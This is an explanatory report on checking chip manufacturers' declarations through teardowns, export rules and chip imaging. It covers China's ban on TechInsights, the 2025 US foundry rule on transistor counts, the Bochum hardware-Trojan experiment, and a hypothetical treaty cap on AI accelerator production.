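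China later suspended several of the measures it had announced on 9 October, but apparently not its ban on TechInsights. Pillsbury, a US law firm, lists six suspended notices, all export controls on materials and technology such as rare earths and batteries. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2025), a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade centre, describes the changes China made to the entity list in November 2025. China lifted or suspended measures against companies it had listed that March and April, but left the October listing in place.

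A year later China extended the suspension for two months, again only for the 11 US entities listed in April 2025, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*. *China*, from the trade-policy database Global Trade Alert, gives no revocation date for the TechInsights listing, so the ban seems to stand as of November 2026.

### Phones still reach the laboratory

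TechInsights still obtained Huawei's next phone after the ban. It published its finding on the phone's Kirin 9030 chip on 11 December 2025, nine weeks after the listing. Tom's Hardware had predicted this, reasoning that a laboratory outside China could still dismantle any device it acquired. TechInsights has not explained how it got the phone, but this may not have been difficult. A buyer doesn't have to tell the shop who will take the phone apart, and anyone can resell it once it is abroad.

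*Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, by Bùi, describes the reviewer Geekerwan's work on the Kirin 9030's successor. The public can read about the insides of two recent generations of Huawei phone chips, but so far not about those of the Ascend 950.

The ban matters more for accelerators, which were already harder to get. A data-centre operator that sold one to TechInsights would now be breaking Chinese rules, and Huawei might be able to trace the card through its serial number. TechInsights had its 910C samples before the ban, so they aren't evidence that it can still get new ones. TechInsights or another laboratory may also have opened a newer accelerator and kept the results for paying clients.

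The ban may also deter people in China who could supply photographs, documents or specimens. Chen Jia, an independent analyst quoted in ABS News Service's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates* (2025), thought it would alarm Chinese technology consultancies and reviewers. He also said TechInsights' reports had attracted Chinese technology companies, so the firm may have lost customers as well as sources.

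An inspector who hired a second laboratory might not avoid the ban for long. The Chinese government could ban that laboratory too, and sellers who had seen the first case might be wary of any foreign buyer.

### The right to open a chip and the right to obtain one

Chen Jia also warned that "unauthorised" teardowns carried legal risks. But the laws that protect chip layouts don't require a laboratory to get the designer's authorisation. Section 906 of the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 allows copying a layout, which the statute calls a mask work, for teaching, analysis or evaluation. Photographing a die layer by layer makes such a copy. The section also lets the owner of a legitimately made chip use or resell it, but not reproduce it, without the designer's consent.

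The European directive of December 1986 on semiconductor topographies (layouts) has a similar exception. Member states must give designers exclusive rights, but those rights don't cover reproduction for analysis, evaluation or teaching. Canada, where TechInsights has its headquarters, also exempts analysis and research under its Integrated Circuit Topography Act.

Article 23 of China's own regulations on layout designs, in force since 2001, also allows people to copy a protected layout for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching without asking or paying the owner. When the commerce ministry listed TechInsights, it relied on China's laws on foreign trade, national security and foreign sanctions. It did not accuse the company of infringing Huawei's layout rights.

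These exceptions protect someone who already has a chip, but they don't require anyone to sell one. A data-centre operator may refuse, or may have promised the manufacturer not to resell its hardware. Export controls may keep a card from leaving the country, and a listing like that of TechInsights makes it unlawful for the Chinese party to sell one. An inspectorate could therefore be free to copy every layer of an Ascend 950 and still have no lawful way to buy one in China. If a production limit relied on teardowns, the agreement would have to provide access to chips, for example by requiring data-centre operators to hand over cards that the inspector selects.

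## The US foundry rule of 2025: which declarations a teardown can test

A production limit would require foundries to declare what they make, and a US rule already relies on similar declarations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 16 January 2025, three months after TSMC learned that its dies were in Huawei's accelerators. Foundries had to comply from 31 January. The rule determines which chips a foundry can ship without an export licence, based on what certain companies are willing to attest about them. It doesn't limit how many accelerators anyone may make.

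### A presumption and three ways to overcome it

The rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, such as the fin-based ones in the Kirin 9030. A foundry or OSAT that wants to export such a chip must presume that it is a controlled accelerator for data centres. As the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule, the company then needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world, unless one of these parties attests that the chip falls below the limits:

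- **The designer**, if BIS has approved or authorised it. It provides a datasheet or similar statement of the chip's performance. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of the countries on two US lists, have no parent company in China or another restricted country, and agree to supply information for the foundry's reports.
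- **The foundry**, if it packages the die itself outside China and the other restricted countries. It attests to the number of transistors in the finished package.
- **An approved OSAT**, which packages the die and makes the same attestation. The first list had 24 companies.

The attested transistor count must be below 30 billion. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The rule gives no higher limit for 2028, so read literally, the limit falls back to 30 billion that year, presumably because of a drafting mistake.

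Foundries must also report every quarter on the controlled chips they sell to authorised designers, listing the designer, product names and quantity. They attach a questionnaire about the customer, with questions such as whether the customer has no website, is paying more than the market price, or has ordered more chips than a company of its size would need.

Of everything the rule requires, these reports most resemble the product declarations that a production limit would need. But they leave out chips sold to approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Alphabet, which design many of the world's AI accelerators. BIS wanted to watch the customers it knew least about, whereas an inspector enforcing a production limit would first need figures for the largest designers.

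### Why BIS chose transistors over performance

The legal definition of a controlled accelerator is still based on performance. BIS scores a chip by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore scores 4,800. A data-centre chip is controlled if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and its score divided by its die area in mm² is at least 5.92.

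A foundry can't easily check a customer's claim about this score, especially if its contract bars it from looking at the design file. BIS preferred node and transistor count because the foundry knows the node and can establish the transistor count by talking to the OSAT.

BIS had already used transistor counts in its October 2023 guidance, where it told foundries to investigate orders for products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled level of performance. Nothing in that guidance helped a foundry check what a customer said about an order for a 45-billion-transistor chip.

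Even the 30-billion-transistor threshold is an imperfect substitute for a performance limit. Suppose a data-centre chip has a 250 mm² die made on SMIC's N+3 process. At that process's calculated density of 113.4 million transistors per mm², the chip has 28.4 billion transistors. If it performs 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, its total processing performance is 1,600, or 6.4 per mm², which meets the definition of a controlled accelerator. A teardown would still confirm an attestation that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The attestation removes only the presumption that the chip is controlled, so a foundry that knew its real performance would still need a licence.

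### Working out the count

The rule's full term for the attested number is the "aggregated approximated transistor count". To calculate it, the company takes each logic die in the package that was made at 16/14 nm or below or has non-planar transistors, and multiplies the die's area by the transistor density of its process node. It then adds up the results. Memory dies and logic dies from older planar processes don't count.

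On N+3, 30 billion transistors take up about 265 mm² of silicon (30,000 million ÷ 113.4 million per mm²). The limits for four processes follow, based on densities calculated from Ahmad and Wagner's measurements and on their projection for a process on a par with TSMC's N5.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Area at 30 billion | Area at 35 billion | Area at 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
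| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | 323 mm² | 377 mm² | 431 mm² |
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | 279 mm² | 325 mm² | 371 mm² |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | 265 mm² | 309 mm² | 353 mm² |
| N5 class | 137.8 | 218 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |

SMIC's processes are included only as examples, because a foundry that packages its chips in China cannot overcome the presumption with its own attestation.

The Kirin 9030, at about 140 mm², would have 15.9 billion transistors by this method. The Ascend 910B's 666 mm² die would have about 72 billion at N6's density. TSMC made it on a version of its 7 nm process that may be less dense, but the die would be under the limit only if the density were below 45 million transistors per mm². Sophgo is a Chinese company, so it could not have become an approved or authorised designer. If the rule had been in force, TSMC would have needed a licence to ship these dies.

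BIS describes density as the number of transistors that "can be fabricated" per mm² on a node, but gives no formula for it. The lack of a formula matters for chips close to the limit. Counting the transistors in a flip-flop as Jones does raises N+3's density to 119.9 million per mm², which raises the calculated count for a 255 mm² die from 28.9 to 30.6 billion. A laboratory that got the higher figure would not have shown that the foundry's declaration was false.

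BIS warns that its approximation may be much higher than the real number of transistors. For most chips it is probably too high, because analogue circuits use large transistors and designers leave gaps between logic cells for wiring. BIS therefore tells companies that if a die's approximate count is below the limit, its real count will not exceed the limit.

Cache memory is an exception that BIS doesn't mention. The 128 KiB block that Ahmad and Wagner measured on the Kirin 9030 stores about 1.05 million bits in 0.0392 mm². With the usual six transistors per bit, that is about 160 million transistors per mm², about 40% more than the formula gives for logic. If 60% of a 260 mm² die were cache this dense and the rest averaged 80 million transistors per mm², the die would have about 33 billion transistors, but the approximation would give 29.5 billion. Few chips contain that much cache, but some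 AI accelerators rely on large amounts of on-chip memory.

In borderline cases the rule lets a foundry or OSAT use design software to estimate the number of transistors from the layout (GDS) file. An outside laboratory can't easily check this estimate. If a 280 mm² die on N+3 has 31.8 billion transistors by the approximation, the foundry could still attest, perhaps correctly, that the layout contains only 27 billion. To test that figure, the laboratory would have to image enough of the die to make its own count. The foundry may be unable to use this option if its contract stops it from analysing the file.

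### What a specimen could refute

Companies don't normally publish the attestations they make under this rule, so a laboratory usually can't refute them. Finding 60 billion transistors in a chip doesn't show that anyone lied, because the foundry may have had a licence or the designer may have been approved. TechInsights could measure such a chip, but BIS would have to compare the measurements with the paperwork. The rule lets US officials visit approved companies, but doesn't set up a programme for buying finished chips.

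If BIS had the paperwork, the node would be the easiest declaration for it to test. The rule avoids part of the problem with node names because it also covers every logic chip with non-planar transistors. If a foundry declared a die as an older planar product, one cross-section showing fins would disprove it. Among the newer nodes, a false declaration could understate the transistor count. A 250 mm² die has 26.9 billion transistors at N6 density but 34.5 billion at N5-class density, and a laboratory could tell the two processes apart.

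Once the package is open, anyone with a microscope can easily measure the die area, so a foundry would gain little by misstating it. Area and node are enough to recalculate the approximate transistor count, so a specimen can refute an attestation that relied on that count, unless the result is too close to the limit. BIS chose this measure for foundries that can't read the design file, and it suits an outside laboratory because the laboratory can't read the file either.

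Whether a package contains HBM matters only from 2027, and only if the package has at least 30 billion transistors. X-rays can show memory stacks beside the processor without the package being opened, and finding HBM in one package would disprove a statement that the product has none. Finding no HBM would be weaker evidence that the statement is true, because the same die might also be sold in a version with HBM. HBM connections on the die would suggest that the designer at least intended such a version.

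Performance is much harder to check from the silicon, because the score depends on how many arithmetic units the chip has and how fast they run, and an image can show only the units. A chip with 100,000 units, each completing one 16-bit multiplication and addition per cycle, scores 4,800 at 1.5 GHz and 4,480 at 1.4 GHz. The laboratory could instead run the chip and measure its speed. A result above the limit would refute the designer's claim, but a lower one wouldn't confirm it, because the seller might have disabled some cores or limited the clock in software.

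The foundry rule accepts an approved designer's datasheet as evidence of a chip's performance, so the companies BIS trusts most attest to the quantity that a teardown can check least well. By contrast, the January 2026 rule that lets companies apply to export Nvidia's H200 accelerator and similar chips to China requires independent performance testing in the US (BIS, 2026).

Examining a chip helps least with checking the designer's identity. As in the Sophgo case, investigators need corporate and order records to establish which company placed the order, who owns it and where it is headquartered.

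### Dies declared singly and packaged together

The rule counts transistors per package because a customer could otherwise divide an accelerator into several dies. If a designer ordered dies the size of the Kirin 9030 on N+3, each with 15.9 billion transistors, a package with one die would be well below the limit, but two would bring the total to 31.8 billion and exceed it. A laboratory that received only a loose die would miss this, so the finished package is the better specimen. It also shows whether anyone added HBM.

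A package that exceeds the limit does not by itself show who made the false statement. The foundry may have attested to one die per package while the customer had another company combine two. Someone could also, with difficulty, remove dies from their original packages and reuse them. Package markings and the OSAT's records would help distinguish these cases.

Foundries seem to take the risk at the packaging stage seriously. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders to be packaged at facilities in China, even when the OSAT was an approved company. This was stricter than the rule, which restricts where a foundry can package chips but not where an approved OSAT can.

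The limit applies to each package, so a manufacturer can also get around it by putting two packages with 28 billion transistors each on one server card. Both attestations would be true, and a teardown would find nothing to contradict them. The card would probably perform worse than a single large accelerator, because communication between packages is slower than within one, but it could still be useful.

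### Objections from the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most of the US chip industry, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that such chips are far below the limit and unlikely to be used for AI training. This would exempt N+3 dies of up to 88 mm². Four 85 mm² dies would each be exempt, although a package containing all four would have about 38.6 billion transistors. The association anticipated part of this problem and suggested that BIS could limit the exemption to chips without HBM or similar features, such as connections between dies.

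It also asked for exemptions for foundries' own test chips and for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A batch normally yields a few hundred dies per design, too few to supply a large data centre. An inspector who buys finished products would be very unlikely to find any of these chips, so the exemptions would make little difference to market sampling.

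A more fundamental objection concerned timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it can ship the wafers, but the OSAT hasn't packaged anything yet, so it can attest only to a plan. BIS could deal with this by asking for another attestation after packaging, and it could check some of the plans by buying the resulting products.

The association also wanted BIS to exclude dummy transistors, which aren't part of the circuit but help the foundry process the die evenly. Excluding them would not change the approximate count, which is density times area regardless of what the transistors do, but it would lower a count taken from the layout file. To check that lower count, a laboratory might have to trace the wiring to tell dummy transistors from working ones, which would make the teardown far more expensive.

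In an analysis co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, CSIS pointed out that the rule reaches well beyond AI chips. A foundry may need a licence to ship even an ordinary 16 nm chip if it can't get an attestation from a company that BIS accepts. CSIS also questioned whether BIS had the capacity to enforce the rule.

### Doubts about whether the rule applied

For about a year and a half it was unclear how much of the foundry rule was in effect. Its presumption depended for its effect on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued the same week. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A foundry might therefore still have to presume that a chip was controlled, yet need no licence to send it to a designer outside China. The announcement thus affected the foundry rule indirectly, although Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker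 wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes it as applying to the foundry rule itself.

In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* moved the foundry rule's deadline for authorised designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December. An applicant keeps its authorised status for 180 days after applying.

Members of Congress worried that Chinese companies would use the uncertainty to order chips through foreign subsidiaries. In June, two senators asked BIS to deal with custom orders of this kind, Reuters' *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* reported. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing that making advanced AI chips for front companies already broke the rules and that there was no loophole, according to United Daily News's *美商務部次長* (2026). In August, John Moolenaar, who chairs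 the House committee on China, asked BIS to state clearly that the foundry rule remained in effect. He wrote that foundries had generally complied with it, according to Tom's Hardware, so the uncertainty may have had little effect on what they shipped.

BIS replaced the disputed licence requirement in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a new interim rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens the controls on foundries and OSATs. The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), foundries and OSATs now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Designers in Israel can't qualify as authorised, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS hasn't approved.

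No penalty under the foundry rule appears to have become public. TSMC reportedly faced a penalty of $1 billion or more, but it would be for dies made before the rule existed. Moolenaar asked BIS to tell his committee by 31 August whether it had found any chips diverted because someone had ignored the rule, but no answer seems to have been published.

BIS does impose large fines for other export violations. Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million for unlicensed shipments to a Chinese customer between November 2020 and July 2022. Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026) reports that the penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. The settlement came more than three and a half years after the last shipment.

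## Comparing finished chips with their design files: proving what a die does

The US foundry rule accepts an approved designer's datasheet as evidence of how powerful a chip is. An inspector who distrusts the datasheet has to examine the silicon to work out what the die does. One photograph is usually enough to tell a phone processor from an AI accelerator. Proving that a die contains exactly the circuits its maker declared takes far more imaging, and the published experiments have covered only a few square millimetres at a time.

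### Reading a floorplan

Different kinds of circuits look different even at low magnification. Memory forms smooth rectangles because one tiny cell repeats in rows and columns. Logic has an uneven texture because design software places many kinds of small cells wherever they fit. Radio circuits have large, irregular shapes, often including spiral coils. Connections to other chips usually sit along the edges. An analyst outlines these regions, compares them with known blocks from earlier products, and counts the ones that repeat.

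A phone processor has general-purpose cores, a graphics processor, and separate blocks for the camera, the display and often the modem. A network switch chip has high-speed links around much of its edge and large memories for data packets and address tables. Most of a data-centre accelerator's area consists of many copies of one compute core, each with arithmetic circuits and local memory. The published photograph of the Ascend 910B shows 25 such cores.

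The memory interface is another strong clue. A stack of HBM has traditionally needed 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 for the memory in a typical phone, so its interface forms a long, dense strip along the edge of the die. A phone chip designer has no good reason to include one. But a missing HBM interface doesn't rule out an accelerator. Some accelerators use only on-chip memory, and others have the interface on a separate die, so the inspector should look at every die in the package.

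An inspector may be able to get a floorplan without destroying the chip, because silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, photographed the lowest wiring through the backs of two older chips, using digital cameras with their infrared filters removed. He could identify and count the memories, data converters and input/output circuits. The resolution was about a micrometre, too coarse to show single logic gates. He still expects the method to measure a memory block's size to within a few rows or columns, even on a node below 10 nm.

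This method works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. The Kirin 9030 has memory on top, which a laboratory would have to remove first. Accelerator dies usually have their backs towards the heat sink, so an inspector could take off the cooler, photograph the die and return a working card. That could make data-centre operators more willing to lend hardware. Huang adds that the method works best on open designs, because with a closed one the analyst doesn't know what to look for.

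### Where the categories overlap

Graphics chips are the hardest to classify because the arithmetic used to render games is also useful for AI. Nvidia has sold the same AD102 die in the GeForce RTX 4090 for gamers and the L40 for data centres. A foundry could truthfully declare it a graphics chip, and even a perfect image of the die wouldn't show which card it was meant for. The display and video circuits take up little of the die and don't prevent its use for AI. A production limit would therefore have to define an accelerator by something an analyst can measure, such as the number of arithmetic units, rather than by its intended market.

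Manufacturers often disable some of a die's cores, either because the cores are faulty or to make a cheaper version of the product. A photograph shows the disabled cores too, so it gives only an upper bound on performance, while a speed test gives only a lower bound. Under a production limit, it would be safer to count all the cores built, although this would penalise manufacturers that sell partly defective dies.

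A floorplan also shows little detail inside a block. If a foundry declares a networking chip that performs some arithmetic on passing data, the analyst may find a large array of logic without being able to tell what it calculates. The inspector could then ask for the design file and check whether the chip matches it.

### The Bochum experiment

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and UCLouvain worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office to test how well comparing a chip with its design files works. They were looking for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made to a circuit after the designer has sent it to the foundry. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) describes their tests on four research chips made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Moos had designed the chips for his doctorate, so the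 team had both the silicon and the genuine files.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the "red team" changed the design files because nobody could add circuits to the finished chips. The team made ten changes at random positions in each of the four files. At four of these positions, the chip had a logic cell where the altered file showed only filler, an inert cell that occupies a gap. At the other six, the chip had a different logic cell from the one in the file. The "blue team" had to find the 40 changes, which affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells, without knowing what or where they were.

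The blue team imaged only the lowest layer of each chip, which contains the logic cells. To reach it from the back, they milled away part of the package and silicon with a computer-controlled machine, then etched off the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide. They took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope and stitched them together with software.

Next they had to line up the stitched image with the design file. The image was mirrored, because they had taken it from the back, and stitching errors had distorted it into a slight trapezoid. Rotating and scaling it was therefore not enough, and they had to correct the perspective as well. After that, the software could cut out the picture of each cell and apply two tests:

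- Where the file showed filler, it looked for vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright spots. Filler has none, so vias indicated an added logic cell.
- Where the file showed a logic cell, it compared the picture with another cell of the same declared type. If the two looked too different, it flagged a replacement. For types that resembled each other closely, it compared only the positions of the vias.

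| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time | 34 h | 23 h | 53 h | 36 h |
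| Computing time | 2 h | 3 h | 5 h | 4 h |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. They also had 517 false alarms, or one in about 6,600 cells, which is few enough for a person to check by eye. They attribute 161 of the false alarms to dust or debris. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair could hide a whole row of cells. They expect better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips.

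Six replacements per chip are too few to prove that the method is reliable, even though it found all of them on the three older nodes. A method that missed 39% of replacements would still find all six about 5% of the time. The three misses at 28 nm may not be due to the node, because the pictures of that chip were also worse.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to get a clean pattern of vias, then flagged a cell only if another type fitted it better than the declared one. This method found all 24 replacements, including the three that the first method had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. Checking 5,000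 cells by eye would take 14 hours at ten seconds each. The analysis of the 28 nm chip took a little over a day on an ordinary laptop.

The better detection rate is weaker evidence than the original result, because the answers were already public when Dorschel and colleagues developed their method. Some cells with different functions also look alike from the back of the die. This matters to someone looking for subtle sabotage, but hardly to an inspector who suspects that a phone processor is really an accelerator.

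### From 28 nm to current chips

Even the newest process in the experiment, 28 nm, dates from about 2011, and the 90 nm generation dates from about 2004. Both use flat transistors without fins. A typical 28 nm logic cell is about 0.8 µm tall, according to Huang, while cells on SMIC's N+3 are 0.228 µm tall. An image of N+3 would need about 3.5 times as many pixels in each direction, or 12 times as many per square millimetre, to show a cell in the same detail.

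The chips were also small. The four examined areas together cover less than 6 mm², under 1% of the Ascend 910B's die. At the speed the team achieved on the 28 nm chip, imaging the lowest layer of a 140 mm² Kirin 9030 would take about seven months. Imaging it with 12 times as many pixels would take more than seven years. The 910B's die is almost five times the size of the Kirin's.

A better-equipped laboratory should be much faster, and several microscopes could divide the work. At the Bochum team's 28 nm speed, imaging one layer of the Kirin 9000s would take more than five months, compared with the earlier estimate of about 12 days. Even so, imaging a whole layer of a modern die takes weeks or months, so an inspector couldn't do it for every sample.

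### What a declared design file changes

Without a design file, the laboratory has to extract the full circuit and then work out what millions of connected gates do. One misread connection can change what the circuit appears to do. With a file, the laboratory knows what should be at each position, so it only has to check whether the image matches. A speck of dust then leaves only one position unchecked.

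The file also lets the inspector check a small part of the die instead of all of it. The Bochum team needed the whole layer because they were looking for ten altered cells among hundreds of thousands. If a foundry has declared a phone processor and made an accelerator, almost every part of the die will differ from the file, so the first patch checked should reveal the mismatch.

Detecting a partial substitution would take more patches. Suppose the foundry has used 5% of the die for undeclared circuits, and the inspector images 60 square patches, each 100 µm on a side, at random positions chosen after obtaining the chip. The probability that every patch misses the altered area is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. The patches cover 0.6 mm². Imaging them would take 22 hours at the Bochum team's speed for 28 nm chips, and between 11 and 12 days with the extra pixels needed for N+3.

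The comparison only shows that the chip contains the declared layout. Someone must still establish what that layout does, because GDSII, the usual format for sending a design to a foundry, mostly records shapes and their positions. The designer could also provide the circuit description. The inspector could then use standard design software to check that the layout implements that circuit, instead of reconstructing the circuit from the silicon.

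Designers would be reluctant to hand over design files, which contain most of what a competitor would need to copy the product. A reduced file might be enough for matching the chip to its design. The code Puschner and colleagues demonstrated reads a version with only the standard cells and the first layer of metal. This would keep much of the wiring secret, but it would also make it harder for the inspector to confirm what the design does.

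A foundry that supplies a design file only after an inspector has bought a chip could write the file to match that chip. To prevent this, the foundry could deposit a cryptographic hash of each file before production. A hash is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the design but changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector would ask for the file itself only after choosing a chip to examine.

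The Bochum method doesn't check the wiring above the cells. If someone connected the same cells differently, an image of the lowest layer would look identical. A foundry probably couldn't turn a phone processor into a useful accelerator by rewiring it, since the large arithmetic arrays would still be missing. Changes to the wiring could matter more for a chip that already contains such arrays.

### X-ray imaging of whole chips

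Checking the wiring with an electron microscope means delayering the chip. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started its RAVEN programme to speed this up, aiming to image every layer of about one square centimetre of a modern chip in under a month. That area is smaller than the Kirin 9030's die and less than a sixth of the 910B's.

X-rays can record all the layers together. In ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam moves across the chip in overlapping steps while a detector records how each spot scatters it, and software reconstructs an image from these patterns. Images from many angles give a three-dimensional model in which the analyst can view any layer. In ordinary tomography, the beam would have to pass through the whole width of a flat chip at some angles, so researchers usually cut out a tiny pillar. Laminography tilts the axis of rotation so the chip can stay whole.

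In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) used laminography on a chip made on a 16 nm process. Their overview scan covered a 300 × 300 µm square at 500 nm resolution and took 30 hours. A closer scan of a circle 40 µm across reached 19 nm resolution and took 60 hours. In part of the closer scan, the lowest metal wiring matched the design file. The researchers then put a false pattern into the file, much as the Bochum team had, and their software found the mismatch.

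The instrument can reach any part of a 12 × 12 mm area. The Kirin 9030 would barely fit, but the 910B's die, at 21 × 31 mm, is too large. For a 140 mm² die, the published speeds make time a much greater obstacle than size.

| Method | Resolution | Covered in one scan | Time for one scan | Time for 140 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy of one layer (Puschner and colleagues) | Enough for 28 nm cells | 0.96 mm² | 36 h | 7 months |
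| Ptychographic laminography (Holler and colleagues) | 19 nm | Circle 40 µm across | 60 h | About 760 years |
| Ptychographic tomography (Aidukas, 2024) | 4 nm | About 130 µm³ | 40 h | About 5,000 years for a depth of 1 µm |
| Full-field laminography (Argonne, 2025) | About 50 nm | About 43 × 32 µm | Minutes | About 2 years at 10 minutes a scan |

The figure of 4 nm comes from Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. They imaged part of a commercial chip from a 7 nm process, using bursts of short exposures to correct for a wobble in the beam. At their stated rate of 14,000 resolution elements per second, they could image a cube about 5 µm on each side in 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgrade to the institute's X-ray source could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. Even at that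 speed, imaging the lowest micrometre of a Kirin 9030 would take more than 120 years.

A full-field microscope is faster because it captures a whole picture at once. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (Nikitin, Mittone and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the upgraded Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, and tested on a chip. But the narrowest wires on N+3 repeat every 32.5 nm, so a resolution of 50 nm would blur them. Such a microscope might resolve the upper wiring and the outlines of larger blocks, which would add some detail to a floorplan but wouldn't verify every connection.

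Scanning at finer resolution takes much longer because the number of X-rays needed rises steeply. Holler and colleagues expected better sources and optics to deliver 10,000 times as many usable X-rays. They calculated that this would either improve the resolution only about tenfold in the same scanning time or let them image a square millimetre at 50 nm in under 30 hours. Even at that speed, imaging the Kirin 9030 would take up to six months.

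Smaller instruments don't need a building-sized X-ray source, but they are even further from being able to image current nodes. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, imaged part of a 130 nm chip with X-rays generated in a layer of platinum on the chip itself. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that a newer detector cut the time for a scan of this kind from about 240 hours to just over 10. The scan covered about 1,200 µm³ of a 130 nm chip, equivalent to a cube less than 11 µm on each side, and the paper's image analysis suggests that two hours would have been enough.

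"Non-destructive" also needs some qualification. The full-field microscope's images start to blur when a sample is thicker than about 50 µm, so a laboratory would normally have to thin a die first. *BeST* (2026) likewise thinned a 40 nm microcontroller from the back before imaging a region of it with ptychography. The circuits survive and the laboratory can scan them again, but the owner wouldn't get the chip back in its original condition.

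Argyriou (2026), in *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads*, considers X-ray imaging strategically relevant for verifying that chips made overseas match their designs. He works at an X-ray facility and argues for public investment in such facilities. The Swiss researchers Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), however, write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that the method is still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They propose to speed it up by taking advantage of chips' flat layers.

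With a design file, an inspector could take fewer X-ray images, because software can fill in some of the missing information from the expected pattern. But software that relies on the declared design may produce an image that matches the file even where the chip differs. It would be safer to give the software only general rules about chip layouts and keep the declared file for the comparison afterwards.

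### How much imaging each claim needs

One photograph, or an infrared image if the package allows it, is normally enough to check a declaration that a die is a phone processor and not an accelerator. Checking the maker and node also requires a few cross-sections. If the foundry declares a particular layout, the inspector can image random patches of the lowest layer, which should take days or weeks and would expose any large substitution.

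The laboratory would have to image the entire lowest layer to show that the die contains nothing beyond the declared cells. To verify every connection, it would also have to image all the wiring, which on the Kirin 9030 means 14 more layers. An inspector would not need this much imaging to detect most violations of a production limit, since an undeclared accelerator is too large to hide among a few altered cells.

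## A sampling programme under a cap on accelerator production: a worked example

Suppose a group of governments caps the number of AI accelerators that foundries may make each year, and sets up an inspectorate to check the foundries' declarations. No such agreement exists, but researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could verify one, mostly by putting inspectors and instruments inside the factories. Buying chips on the open market would have to add something to those inspections, or replace them in countries that refused to admit inspectors.

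### What treaty proposals prefer

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor AI chips from the fabrication of the logic dies and HBM, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared data centre. Production would stop wherever such monitoring was not feasible. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the US and China, could also limit the number of AI chips made each year. This example assumes a cap of that kind. The limit would leave room to replace old chips, but not to build a stockpile that would let a country leave the treaty and quickly develop dangerous AI.

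Scher and colleagues expect the monitoring to have little effect on other products, because phone chips are "easily differentiated" from AI chips, which have large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But they note that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside. One of their precedents is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile plant. An X-ray of a lorry carrying wafers couldn't show whether they hold phone processors or accelerators, so someone would still have to examine the dies.

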